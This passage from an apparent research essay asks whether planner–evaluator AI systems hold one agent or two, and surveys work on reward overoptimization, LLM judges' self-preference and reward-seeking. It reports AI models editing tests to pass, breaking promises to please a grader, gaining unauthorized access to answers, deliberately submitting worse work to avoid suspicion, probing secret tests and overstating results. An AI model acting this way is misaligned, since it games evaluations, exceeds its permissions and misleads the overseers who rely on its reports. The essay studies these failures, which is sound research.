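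### When the evaluator stops learning

The answer can depend heavily on what we include in the system. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, its thermostat will keep working as before, so the thermostat isn't an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it counts as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about most systems trained by reinforcement learning. Once engineers freeze a trained policy, it won't adapt to new consequences of its actions, but the training process would have produced a different policy if the consequences had been different.

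The number of agents the test finds in the diamond system depends on which parts can still change. While the engineers are training both the planner and the evaluator, it finds two. Suppose they freeze the evaluator but keep a search that checks each plan's score before choosing. The search still passes the test, because it would choose differently if someone changed how the machine calculates scores, and its aim is a high score. The frozen evaluator no longer passes, because its estimates stay the same whatever the plans lead to. If the engineers also replace the search with a frozen network that outputs a plan directly, no agent is left in the machine, and we have to include the engineers and their training process to find one.

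Freezing the evaluator also undermines the model of the system as a single agent that values diamonds. That model was accurate because the evaluator passed on information about rewards. With the evaluator frozen, the system will keep making liemonds however few diamonds it gets.

Suppose an evaluator is only partly frozen, so that its forecasts keep up with events but its way of counting diamonds never changes. If liemonds became twenty times as expensive, the liemond plan would make only five of them, and the system would go back to plan 2. But if the liemond plan started to produce glass beads that the evaluator also counted as diamonds, the system would keep choosing it. The system responds to the number of things it counts as diamonds, whether or not they are diamonds. This supports the one-agent view's claim about what such a system values. If the system inspected its heap and then corrected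 its counting, the tool view would be more plausible.

Kenton and colleagues give a more practical example, in which the evaluator is a model of a person. Some researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that it would have no reason to change those opinions. Whether this works depends on how engineers build the model. If they fit it to users' past clicks, a change in how people react to recommendations will change the model, and therefore the recommendations. The system then adapts to its own influence on people, which its designers meant to prevent.

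The choice of variables can also decide which part of a search counts as the agent. If the generator draws plans at random and we list its proposals as a separate variable, the proposals don't respond to the scores. Only the simple step that compares the scores responds to them.

### Counting agents by how well they predict

Dennett has a different way of deciding what counts as an agent. In *True Believers* (1981), he describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. In the physical stance, we predict from its physical makeup. In the design stance, we assume that it will do what its designers built it to do, as when we predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven. In the *intentional stance*, we treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly.

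According to Dennett, anything whose behavior this last strategy predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. The strategy works on people, most animals and chess computers, which won't take your knight if they can see that doing so would lose them a rook. An electrician even used it to protect Dennett's water pump, explaining that lightning always wants the best path to the ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a worse one. We can therefore make good predictions by describing something as misled, without finding anything in it that could regret the mistake.

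Dennett doesn't think this makes belief a matter of taste. In *Real Patterns* (1991), he illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to one simple rule. Some groups of cells drift across the grid like moving objects, and enough of them can form a computer. Dennett imagines one made of about ten trillion cells that plays chess against itself. Someone who knows the rule could predict its next move cell by cell, through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognizes the game can predict it by working out which move is best. The second method is riskier, since the program may play badly, but it takes far less work, and Dennett attributes that saving to a pattern that is really there.

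We could count one player in this grid, since a single program makes every move, or two, since white and black are trying to beat each other. Both descriptions predict the moves. Dennett held that if two such interpretations make equally good sense of everything a thing does, no deeper fact settles which is right.

For the diamond system, the best description depends on what we want to predict. If the evaluator is frozen, "one agent that wants high scores" predicts every choice, and adding a second agent would not improve the predictions. If the engineers are still training the evaluator, the two-agent description also predicts that, after the liemonds arrive, the evaluator will lower its estimate of them and the planner will look for something else the evaluator overrates.

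A description can also work for a long time and then fail. In the narrow search, "it wants diamonds" and "it wants high scores" both correctly predicted plan 2, but only the second predicts liemonds when the search widens. Rohin Shah raised a general form of this problem in response to *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr 2021), which defends Dennett's approach. Shah said that even if a system has been predictable as an agent in every situation so far, we still need a reason to expect this to continue in very different ones. jbkjr replied that we can require a description to work in new situations too, and that to find one we will probably need to know what causes the behavior. Shah agreed. On this reply, the intentional stance still needs experiments like those of Kenton and colleagues to find out which description will keep working.

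Matt MacDermott and colleagues proposed a numerical measure based on Dennett's idea in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). Their measure is highest when a system always takes the one best action for a given goal, and lowest when it acts at random. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such a measure can't show objectively what a system's goal is. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want cheese, this particular cheese, or an end to its hunger, and the measure can't distinguish these goals unless someone first defines each one precisely. They conclude that the measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system.

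They also doubt that goals can be found by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is limited evidence, since networks with very different weights can do the same job and a better method of reading them might have succeeded. Their other argument is more relevant to liemonds. They imagine a mouse that has learned to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They think it can still have cheese as its goal, because a goal depends partly on the outside world. If they are right, a system that recognizes diamonds only by features that liemonds share could still be aiming at diamonds, and pursuing liemonds would be a mistake.

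*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a less demanding approach to Dennett's idea. It offers a way to check whether a system's physical workings are consistent with treating it as a rational agent, rather than comparing predictions. The modeller must first specify a decision problem, including a goal. The check then shows whether the system acts optimally for that goal, given the beliefs that the interpretation assigns to it. Because the result applies to a system paired with a particular decision problem, a system that passes with one problem may also pass with another.

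### Reference frames and the objection to them

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, go further and argue that we can't say whether something is an agent without first adopting a *reference frame*. They start from a common definition, on which an agent is separate from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. In their view, checking any of these conditions requires a choice that the system doesn't determine.

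A reference frame therefore includes a boundary. Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a stick in someone's hand, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning program, we could put its random number generator and its whole neural network inside the boundary, or only the network's last few layers. This choice can change the results of calculations such as which policy is best.

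The frame also has to specify which variables to use when looking for the source of an action. On this point, Abel and colleagues cite Kenton and colleagues, who say that their own results depend on the variables in the model. One of their examples involves a blueprint, the thermometer built from it and the accuracy of the readings. With all three in the model, the blueprint is a decision that aims at accuracy. If we leave out the blueprint, building the thermometer becomes the decision. If we leave out accuracy instead, the blueprint becomes a decision that aims at a certain kind of thermometer.

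Whether a system has a goal depends on a further choice about which goals count, because we can assign a goal to anything. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C has the goal of doing so. Abel and colleagues cite Armstrong and Mindermann's work as one of several attempts to narrow down the possible goals with an extra principle. Whether a system adapts also depends on how we choose to describe it. If a program always takes the plan with the highest score, we can say that it adapts whenever the scores change, or that it applies one fixed rule. The step that compares scores would count as adaptive only under the first description.

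In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object to making agency a property of someone's perspective instead of the system, because it could then no longer be an objective feature of anything. They agree that behavior alone isn't enough to identify an agent, since the best poker player can lose through bad luck and two systems that act alike can work very differently. They look instead at how a system processes information. They distinguish systems that only react (Class I), systems that have a memory or transform their input by fixed rules (Class II), and systems whose own activity changes those rules (Class III). Only Class III can contain agents, though a system in it doesn't have to be one.

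By this standard, a frozen evaluator can't be an agent, because its rules never change, but a critic in training might be. Someone still has to draw a boundary around the system before applying the classes. If the diamond machine's evaluator and search are frozen, its rules are fixed, unless we count the engineers who retrain it as part of the system. Kagan and colleagues' examples put classical on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats, which also switch between fully on and fully off, in Class II. The difference may be whether we include the memory some thermostats have of their last setting.

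Something can depend on a frame and still be objective. Speed is objective, for example, even though a passenger on a moving train is at rest relative to the train and moving relative to the track. However, physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another. Abel and colleagues have no such rules for agency, and they leave a precise definition of a frame to future work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest that Dennett's standard, how well a description predicts or explains, might help. Until someone works this out, Kagan and colleagues' complaint is reasonable when applied to arbitrarily chosen frames, but not to frames in general.

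### What the coarse-grained model supports

The actor-critic system is good evidence that the number of agents depends on the model. The same machine can be modeled as two agents or as one. When the critic's estimates are accurate, the two models make the same predictions about every variable they share, so no experiment on those variables could show that only one count is right.

Modellers can choose the variables, but experiments then determine which of them are decisions, which is why Christiano's diagram failed. The two accurate models are also related, since we can get the single-agent model from the two-agent one by leaving out $Q$, $Y$ and $W$, though we can't recover the critic from the single-agent model. Someone who wants an objective answer can accept both models and say that the machine contains two agents that together form a third, much like the company that Shah described.

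The single-agent and two-agent models give different predictions during an exploit. The single agent values diamonds, so the single-agent model predicts plan 2, while the two-agent model allows for a critic that is still wrong about liemonds. A defender of the tool view can reply that the single agent has made a mistake and will correct it, which is a fair description as long as the critic is learning. If the engineers have frozen the critic, the mistake won't be corrected, and the single-agent model is wrong about both what the machine does now and what it will do later.

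Someone who holds the one-agent view can't simply adopt this model either, because its agent values $R$, and the liemond plan gives that agent nothing. The agent succeeds only in a model that includes the score and leaves out the diamonds. That model also contains exactly one agent, which chooses $A$ to get a high $Y$. Two people could therefore agree that a single agent chose the liemonds and still disagree about whether it got 100 or 0.

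## What experiments on planners and evaluators show

In the diamond example, we know both the score and the number of diamonds. Researchers who study exploits in trained systems have to set up a similar comparison. They let a search use one evaluator, keep a more trustworthy measure out of its reach, and check whether the gap between the two grows as the search gets stronger.

### Searching against a fixed evaluator

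In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), Cobbe and colleagues had one language model write many solutions to each school math problem. A second model, the verifier, trained on solutions marked right or wrong, picked the one to submit. Accuracy rose as the number of solutions per problem increased to about 400, then began to fall. The researchers suspected that the wider search was turning up wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly. Taking a vote among the answers from several top-ranked solutions helped. The best number to include was three to five when there were 100 solutions and about 30 when there were 3,200.

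Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A large "gold" model stood in for human judges, and smaller proxy models learned to imitate its ratings. When a search picked the best of $n$ answers by a proxy's rating, the proxy's score kept climbing while the gold score peaked and then dropped. The gain in gold score followed

$$d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}},$$

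where $d$ measures how far the search has moved from the generator's usual answers, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. To see the shape, take invented values of 1 for $\alpha$ and 0.2 for $\beta$. The gain is then about 0.90 for the best of 10 answers, 1.25 for the best of 1,000 and 1.16 for the best of 60,000.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) finds the same pattern in more elaborate searches, which build a solution step by step while a verifier scores each unfinished attempt. A greedy search keeps only the top attempt, so a single overrated dead end can ruin it. A beam search keeps several, and fails only if that many dead ends outrank every good attempt. Suppose there are 100 dead ends at each step, and each has an independent 1% chance of outranking the good attempts. A greedy search then fails at a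 given step 63% of the time, and a beam search that keeps four attempts fails about 2% of the time. Over ten steps, that 2% grows to about 17%, which is why the paper concludes that beam search reduces the problem without removing it.

Another way to limit the damage is to trust the verifier less. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) studies a rule that samples each answer with a probability proportional to $P(y)\,V(y)^{\alpha}$, where $P$ is the generator's own probability, $V$ is the verifier's score and $\alpha$ now sets how much the score counts. If the logarithm of the score is never off by more than $\delta$, the error can change an answer's probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\alpha\delta}$. For a $\delta$ of 0.1, this limit is about 1.2 when $\alpha$ is 1 and 7.4 when $\alpha$ is 10. The paper recommends setting $\alpha$ by how much the verifier can be trusted instead of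 always making it large.

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (2025), a search through generated images kept whichever ones a classifier recognized most confidently. Past a certain point, one standard measure of quality suddenly worsened while another kept improving. The measure that worsened also rewards variety, and the search picked each image without regard to the others, so lost variety explains much of the drop. Searching too hard for either beauty, as rated by a model, or a match to the description made the images worse on the other. *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search* (2026) likewise warns that a search with a large budget may exploit a verifier's blind spots.

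Verifiers can still be useful. *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025) tested agents that look up answers to hard questions, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. When GLM-4.5 searched more and took the most common answer, it needed about 560 more tool calls to raise its accuracy from 35.7% to 40.8%. Adding a verifier raised accuracy more for the same effort.

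Every view of the planner and evaluator predicts these curves, because they follow from the optimizer's curse and from occasional large flaws in the evaluator, whichever part is the agent. On the one-agent view, the system is getting more of what its evaluator rates highly. On the two-party view, the generator gets past the evaluator more often as it makes more attempts. On the tool view, the evaluator is a measuring tool that works in ordinary conditions but is being used in unusual ones. If we count the builders, they chose a measure that becomes unreliable under heavy use.

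Gao, Schulman and Hilton compared a generator with one about five times its size, and the proxy ended up overrating both by similar amounts. If generators were opponents trying to fool the evaluator, we might expect the more capable one to be better at it. The result fits a search that selects for the evaluator's errors better than it fits one that tries to cause them, but the evidence is weak because they compared only two sizes.

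### An actor that follows its critic

A generator that learns from its evaluator could exploit the evaluator's errors more than one that only supplies candidates. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger studied such a pair in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). Their actor controlled simulated walking and hopping robots and learned by adjusting its actions in whatever direction raised the critic's estimate of future reward. The researchers compared these estimates with the rewards the robots later collected and found that the critic of a popular existing method consistently overestimated the rewards.

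The critic was learning throughout but did not correct itself, because it learned partly from its own predictions. To estimate the value of an action, it added the immediate reward to its own estimate for the next situation, and that estimate assumed the action the actor would take there. If the actor had already shifted toward an action that the critic overrated, the error became part of what the critic learned next.

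Their main remedy was to train two critics and use the lower of the two estimates when updating them. A bad action then looks good only if both critics overrate it. This works well against errors that the critics make independently. It would not help with liemonds if both critics scored them as diamonds, because the lower estimate would also be too high.

The experiment fits the two-party view better than the verifier experiments do, since the actor's behavior changes to match the critic's errors. But nothing in the actor represents those errors as errors. It shifts toward actions with higher estimates from the critic, whether or not those estimates are right. The remedy gives the tool view some support because it makes the system discount its own high estimates, although the engineers had to build this in.

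### One model as author and judge

Many systems now use the same language model to produce work and to rate it. If the planner and the evaluator are parts in conflict, the conflict should be hardest to find in these systems, because both parts have the same weights (the numbers a network learns in training).

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had two copies of a model judge and revise 23 personal essays that students had written for college applications. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail, style and overall quality, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay. The two copies repeated this for five rounds. Both had the same grading guide, and neither was told that the other was a language model. The experiment used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old.

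For comparison, three annotators from a team of 23 graded each essay using the same guide, and no annotator saw two versions of the same essay. Pan and colleagues also used the same model as an offline judge. It received one essay at a time, without any information about the earlier rounds, and had no influence on the rewriting.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did, although their scores for the originals had been roughly the same. In the last round, the human scores fell while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only item on which both human and judge scores rose steadily. With GPT-4, the judge's scores were also inflated, but human scores were still rising in the later rounds.

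The offline judge's scores stayed close to the human ones, so using a language model as a judge doesn't by itself explain the inflation. This is a problem for the one-agent view. If a system's values are its evaluator's ratings, GPT-3.5 seems to have had two sets of values for the same essay, one inside the conversation and one outside it. A defender could answer that the agent is the model together with its context (the text it is given), so the judge in the loop and the offline judge are different agents, each with its own standard. The result is easier to explain on the tool view, which can treat the offline score as the model's better judgment and the inflated score as a mistake. But nobody showed the judge in the loop its offline score, so we don't know whether it would have revised its rating.

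Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds they showed each copy. The author and the judge each received either one or three, which gave four combinations.

| Earlier rounds the author saw | Earlier rounds the judge saw | Gap between the judge's and human scores (GPT-3.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Clear |
| 3 | 3 | Larger |
| 1 | 3 | Not statistically significant |
| 3 | 1 | Not statistically significant |

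The clear gaps appeared only when the author and the judge had seen the same rounds of the exchange. If the author were an opponent, it should have done best when it knew more about the exchange than the judge did. With 23 essays per combination, the experiment could have missed a small gap, but the pattern doesn't support the idea of a cunning author.

Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies are vulnerable to the same shortcuts. As the shared conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish author from judge make up a shrinking share of it, and the copies may drift toward the same misreading of the grading guide. The essay then becomes an adversarial input that neither copy can recognize. This can't be the whole explanation, because the offline judge had the same weights and wasn't misled in the same way. Taking part in the conversation must also matter somehow.

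### Preferring one's own work

A judge can overrate its own model's work even without rounds of rewriting. Researchers call this self-preference, and Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, ask whether it is a bias. Strong models often produce better answers than weak ones, so a strong model that prefers its own answers may be right. According to the paper, earlier studies had trouble settling this because they relied mostly on subjective tasks, where nobody could be certain which answer was better.

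*Self Preference Undermines LM Evaluation* (2025) reports that stronger models are better judges overall, but they overestimate their own accuracy, and as judges they lose more accuracy in the cases where their own answer was wrong. Altering the answers to disguise who wrote them made the judges more accurate, though some alterations didn't help. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues compared 20 models and found that greater capability doesn't reduce self-preference and can make it worse.

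A judge may prefer its own work because it recognizes the work as its own. *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations* supports this explanation with an experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 chose between news summaries labeled with their authors. On one set of articles, swapping the labels reversed the models' preferences, so the labels mattered more than the text. Alternatively, as *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out, a model may simply consider a certain style good and write in that style for the same reason. It would then favor that style no matter who wrote the text.

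On the second explanation, the planner and the evaluator make the same mistakes because they have the same taste, and neither gains at the other's expense. Suppose a model answers 20% of questions wrongly. A judge that misses 20% of those wrong answers, for reasons unrelated to why the model got them wrong, lets through wrong answers to 4% of all questions. A judge with exactly the model's misconceptions lets through all 20%, even without any search for the judge's weaknesses.

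Recent models also misjudge their own work on professional tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI normally do. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier round, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) describe in *We tried to automate Epoch*, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and allowed them too few tokens (the units of text that models write in), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra reported this as an important finding about the models' abilities rather than a fault in its own setup.

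*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a similar failure on a larger scale. Models had to invent a training method as good as a recently published human one that they had never seen. Their best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and their write-ups overstated the results.

GPT-6 Astra's misreading looks like a false belief about what had happened, which is a mistake even on the one-agent view. Another result from Hong and colleagues is harder to classify. Claude Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphic style and still produced a cluttered graph, whereas an Epoch designer made a clean, simple one. The model may have misjudged what Epoch wanted, had different taste, or been unable to do better. We can't tell which from the output alone, as with the liemond plan's score of 100.

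### Whether two agents can share one set of weights

The author and the judge in the essay experiment had the same weights but different instructions, and each responded to what the other wrote. Sharing weights doesn't by itself make them one agent, just as it doesn't when a chess program plays both white and black. Pan and colleagues could also change what the judge saw without changing the author's context, which is the kind of separate intervention that causal tests for agents require.

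In other respects, the two copies look like one agent. They worked from the same grading guide, and neither would gain from the other's mistakes. If engineers trained the model, they could no longer change one role without changing the other. For example, teaching it to write plainer essays might also make it judge ornate ones more harshly. So we could reasonably count the copies as two agents while the model is running and as one while it is learning.

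Some methods hardly separate the planner from the evaluator. *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (2025) includes a series of prompts that instruct the model checking a solution to explain the errors it found, plan corrections, and then draw on the earlier exchanges to write an improved solution itself.

Whether two roles conflict depends less on whether they share weights than on whether they would benefit from different outcomes. We could create a conflict between two copies with the same weights by telling one that it will win if it deceives the other. In the essay experiment, the exploit appeared without that incentive, and it was clearest where the author and the judge had the most in common.

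### Teaching a model what its grader wants

The author and the judge had no reason to deceive each other, but a model in training can benefit from a grader's mistakes. If it receives a high reward whenever the grader approves, it may learn to aim at approval, or it may learn to do what its developers want. The two kinds of model behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. Charles Foster suggested asking what such an agent's choices depend on. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to do this with language models.

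Researchers changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They trained the model on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treated the belief as fact. For instance, the documents might say that OpenAI's automatic grader favors one way of writing a loop in a program and that users prefer another. A second copy of the model read documents with the preferences reversed. The documents described only what each party liked, not how AI systems behave, so they gave the model no behavior to imitate.

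The grader's preferences had to conflict with another party's because, in early trials, a model that learned only that European law required a certain style would conclude that OpenAI's leadership wanted it too. Similarly, a model that learned only what its grader liked might write that way to please users. If the users want the opposite, pleasing them can't be the reason the model writes that way.

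The measure is the gap between the two copies. If $R_1$ is how often the first copy uses a style that the grader likes and the other party dislikes, and $R_2$ is how often the second copy uses it when their preferences are reversed, the gap is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

A positive gap means the model favors the grader. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in most cases. The exception was the model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader in three of four tests, perhaps because its training had been the least successful.

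They then applied it to four checkpoints (saved stages) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. The gaps between other parties, such as users and leadership, changed much less, so getting better at absorbing documents doesn't fully explain the increase. But on two of the four main tests, the increase was small and uncertain.

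Because coding style is harmless, another experiment tested a more serious choice, whether to break a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its task only by using that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. In the other set, the grader rewarded honesty, while the leadership demanded finishing the task at all costs.

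| Stage of o3's training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late stage had broken its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the 87% rate was not new. The 9% is more informative because the model nearly always kept its word in that condition even though leadership wanted the task finished and only the grader wanted honesty. In the first condition, it had broken its promise despite leadership's demand for honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, gave a similar result.

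The o3 results are the most direct evidence in the dispute that a trained model can aim at scores rather than at the results its developers wanted. They don't rule out Turner's point that a robot rewarded for touching diamonds may come to care about diamonds and not about rewards, but they suggest that long training on rewards can push a model toward caring about rewards. They fit Steven Byrnes's warning that an AI's desires come to match its reward function if the reward function keeps changing them for long enough.

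Training that encourages cheating has a stronger effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained two models on coding tasks that they learned to pass by editing the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far the grader's preferences shifted one coding habit in these models. The average shift was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in its unmodified original, and 15 in the other, compared with 2 in its original. The documents contained nothing about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something broader than how to edit them.

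The experiment doesn't show why a model sides with its grader. The model may seek approval for its own sake, like evaluation-child, or it may have another goal and seek approval to avoid being changed. In the second case it would be a values-executor with values its developers don't know about. The tendency also varies with the setting, and the evidence that it grows comes from a single training run. Newer models may be harder to test this way. GPT-5.5 sometimes recognized the choice between grader and user as a test and sided with the user for that reason.

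Højmark and colleagues also collect cases that come closer to a contest with the evaluator. During testing, one of Anthropic's Claude Mythos models gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks." OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what a task's secret tests contained. Unlike a random generator, both models were acting on a picture of how the evaluator worked, as does the program in Foster's example that inspects another for weaknesses. The two-party view describes them well.

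Such behavior isn't inevitable. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often models cheated when a flawed check gave them the chance. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so 4.1% of the time. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives rates for two other companies' models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

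If a model had a 0.8% chance of cheating at each opportunity, and the opportunities were independent, it would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 of them. A model may also cheat rarely either because it wants to do the task or because it wants approval and expects the grader to punish cheating. To distinguish these causes, we would have to change what the model believes about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

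### Looking for the parts inside a network

So far the planner and the evaluator have been separate programs, separate copies of a model, or a model and an external grader. If a single network plans internally, researchers can look for the two parts in its activations, the values it computes as it runs.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, has been useful for studying planning because a careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in search procedure or model of the game. Simple classifiers could predict from the network's activations which directions it would later move and push boxes. When they altered those activations to describe a different route, the network tended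 to take it, so the activations held a plan that the network used. The plans seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time.

Taufeeque and colleagues found similar plans in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024). Their network also sometimes paced in circles before a hard level, which gave it more time to compute. A follow-up, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), worked out part of the mechanism. For each square, some activations stand for moving in a particular direction, and together these trace a path. Their strength also works like a score, so when two paths compete, the one with stronger activations survives and the other fades.

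In this network the plan and its evaluation are therefore the same activations. Proposing a path more strongly is the same as rating it more highly, so there is no answer to whether a bad path won because the planner proposed it too strongly or because the evaluator overrated it. The previous section's calculation showed that we can shift credit between a generator and an evaluator without changing the system's choices. Inspecting that system's internals would have settled how to divide the credit, but inspecting this network's wouldn't, because it doesn't have the separate planner and evaluator that the two-party view requires. The one-agent view fits better, although the network doesn't have one overall score either, since each layer keeps its own plan and values.

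In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues examined Leela Chess Zero, which can suggest a good move in a single pass, without a tree search. In positions with one clearly best line of play, a simple classifier could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's activations with 92% accuracy. Leela's planner and evaluator are only partly separate, because most of the network feeds both the output that suggests moves and the output that rates positions. An error in the shared part could therefore lead Leela both to suggest a bad move and to overrate the resulting position.

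These networks are tiny by current standards. The one Taufeeque and colleagues studied has about 1.3 million weights and plans for only one game. Evidence from a much larger model points to a different kind of separation. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes tasks that are easy to cheat on from those that aren't. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, it behaved differently and earned less reward in training. This shows that a network can use a representation of its grader when it plans, which the Sokoban network has no need to do. But the grader is outside the model, so the finding doesn't show that the model contains an evaluator of its own.

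## Whose standard makes the exploit a failure

Every experiment that found an overrated plan compared the evaluator's score with another standard, such as human grades or the rewards that robots later collected. The researchers chose that standard before each experiment began, so the results can't show that it was the right one.

People who argue about planners and evaluators often write as if nobody had to choose. They assume that once we know which part of the system is the agent, we know whose aims matter, and therefore whether the liemond plan failed. To test this assumption, we have to separate the boundary from the standard. At least four standards appear in the dispute:

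- the *present score*, which is whatever the evaluator now gives the plan
- the agent's *considered judgment*, which is what it would think of the plan later, or if it understood more
- the evaluator's *function*, which is the job that training or natural selection fitted it to do
- the *builders' intention*, which is what the engineers wanted the score to track.

Two of these standards are easy to apply to plan 3. Its present score is 100, the highest available, and it gives the builders no diamonds. The agent's considered judgment and the evaluator's function are harder to apply.

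### An ideal for the evaluator to approximate

Vivek Hebbar's proposal about planners that distrust themselves began with a question about self-improvement. A commenter on Turner's essays had written that the more plans he considers, the more likely he is to find an unusually good one, but also one he wrongly judges to be good. He wanted to improve how he evaluated plans so that he could search more widely without taking too much risk. Hebbar asked, "Improve it with respect to what?" If an agent's only standard is its present evaluator's score, no new evaluator can be an improvement, because wherever the two choose differently, the present evaluator will rate the new one's choice no higher than its own.

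Hebbar answered his own question by supposing that the agent is loyal to an ideal utility function $I$, and that the evaluator $E$ is the agent's rough estimate of $I$. Such an agent can believe that $E$ makes mistakes, and is willing to replace $E$ with an evaluator it expects to be closer to $I$. It can also see that "search widely and take the top score" is a bad plan.

For example, suppose the agent knows that one plan in 100,000 would fool it completely and produce nothing of value. A narrow search would get it 10 diamonds. A wide search through $n$ plans would get it 12 if none of them fooled it, so the wide search is worth about

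$$12 \times 0.99999^{\,n}$$

diamonds. This is more than 10 only if $n$ is below about 18,000. With a million plans it is close to zero, so the agent would stop well short of that. Turner mentions a related sign that someone isn't a grader-optimizer. Such a person would have no strong wish to be handed the plan he would rate highest of all, except perhaps out of curiosity.

The diamond system can't reason like this. If its engineers asked it to score "search widely and take the top score," it would predict a hundred liemonds, count them as diamonds and return 100. If they offered it an evaluator that could recognize liemonds, it would predict that the repaired system would choose plan 2, which it scores at only 9, so it would reject the repair. Hebbar's agent needs some way to represent a plan's worth separately from its score, even if it can't calculate that worth.

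The commenter found the proposal tempting but said he didn't know what his ideal utility function was. One candidate is *coherent extrapolated volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. But the commenter had first read about this idea on a blog, and he asked what he had been trying to approximate before then. He could also decide later that the idea was bad, which is hard to explain if it had been his ultimate standard all along.

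The first part of this objection seems weaker than the second. A child learning to speak gets closer to a grammar she couldn't write down, so an agent might approximate an ideal it can't specify. But other speakers correct the child. If a person changes his mind about what his ideal is, it isn't clear what could show that he was right before and wrong afterward.

Rohin Shah is less troubled by the gap between ordinary and ideal values. He expects an intelligent, careful and reflective agent with enough power to achieve results about as good as its idealized self would, because it is trying to. He considers the difference between his own present and idealized goals small enough to ignore. His argument depends on the agent being reflective, so it doesn't help us judge a machine that only compares scores.

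### Foresight, hindsight and regret

The commenter prefers to start from regret. He describes his evaluations as a mixture of gut feeling, explicit reasoning, philosophy and remembered answers. He believes some ideas can fool him, because he has done things that he rated highly and no longer endorses, and because he sees other people talk themselves into crazy behavior. He can improve without knowing what perfect judgment would look like, by looking for patterns in these mistakes, working through ethical dilemmas and talking to carefully chosen people.

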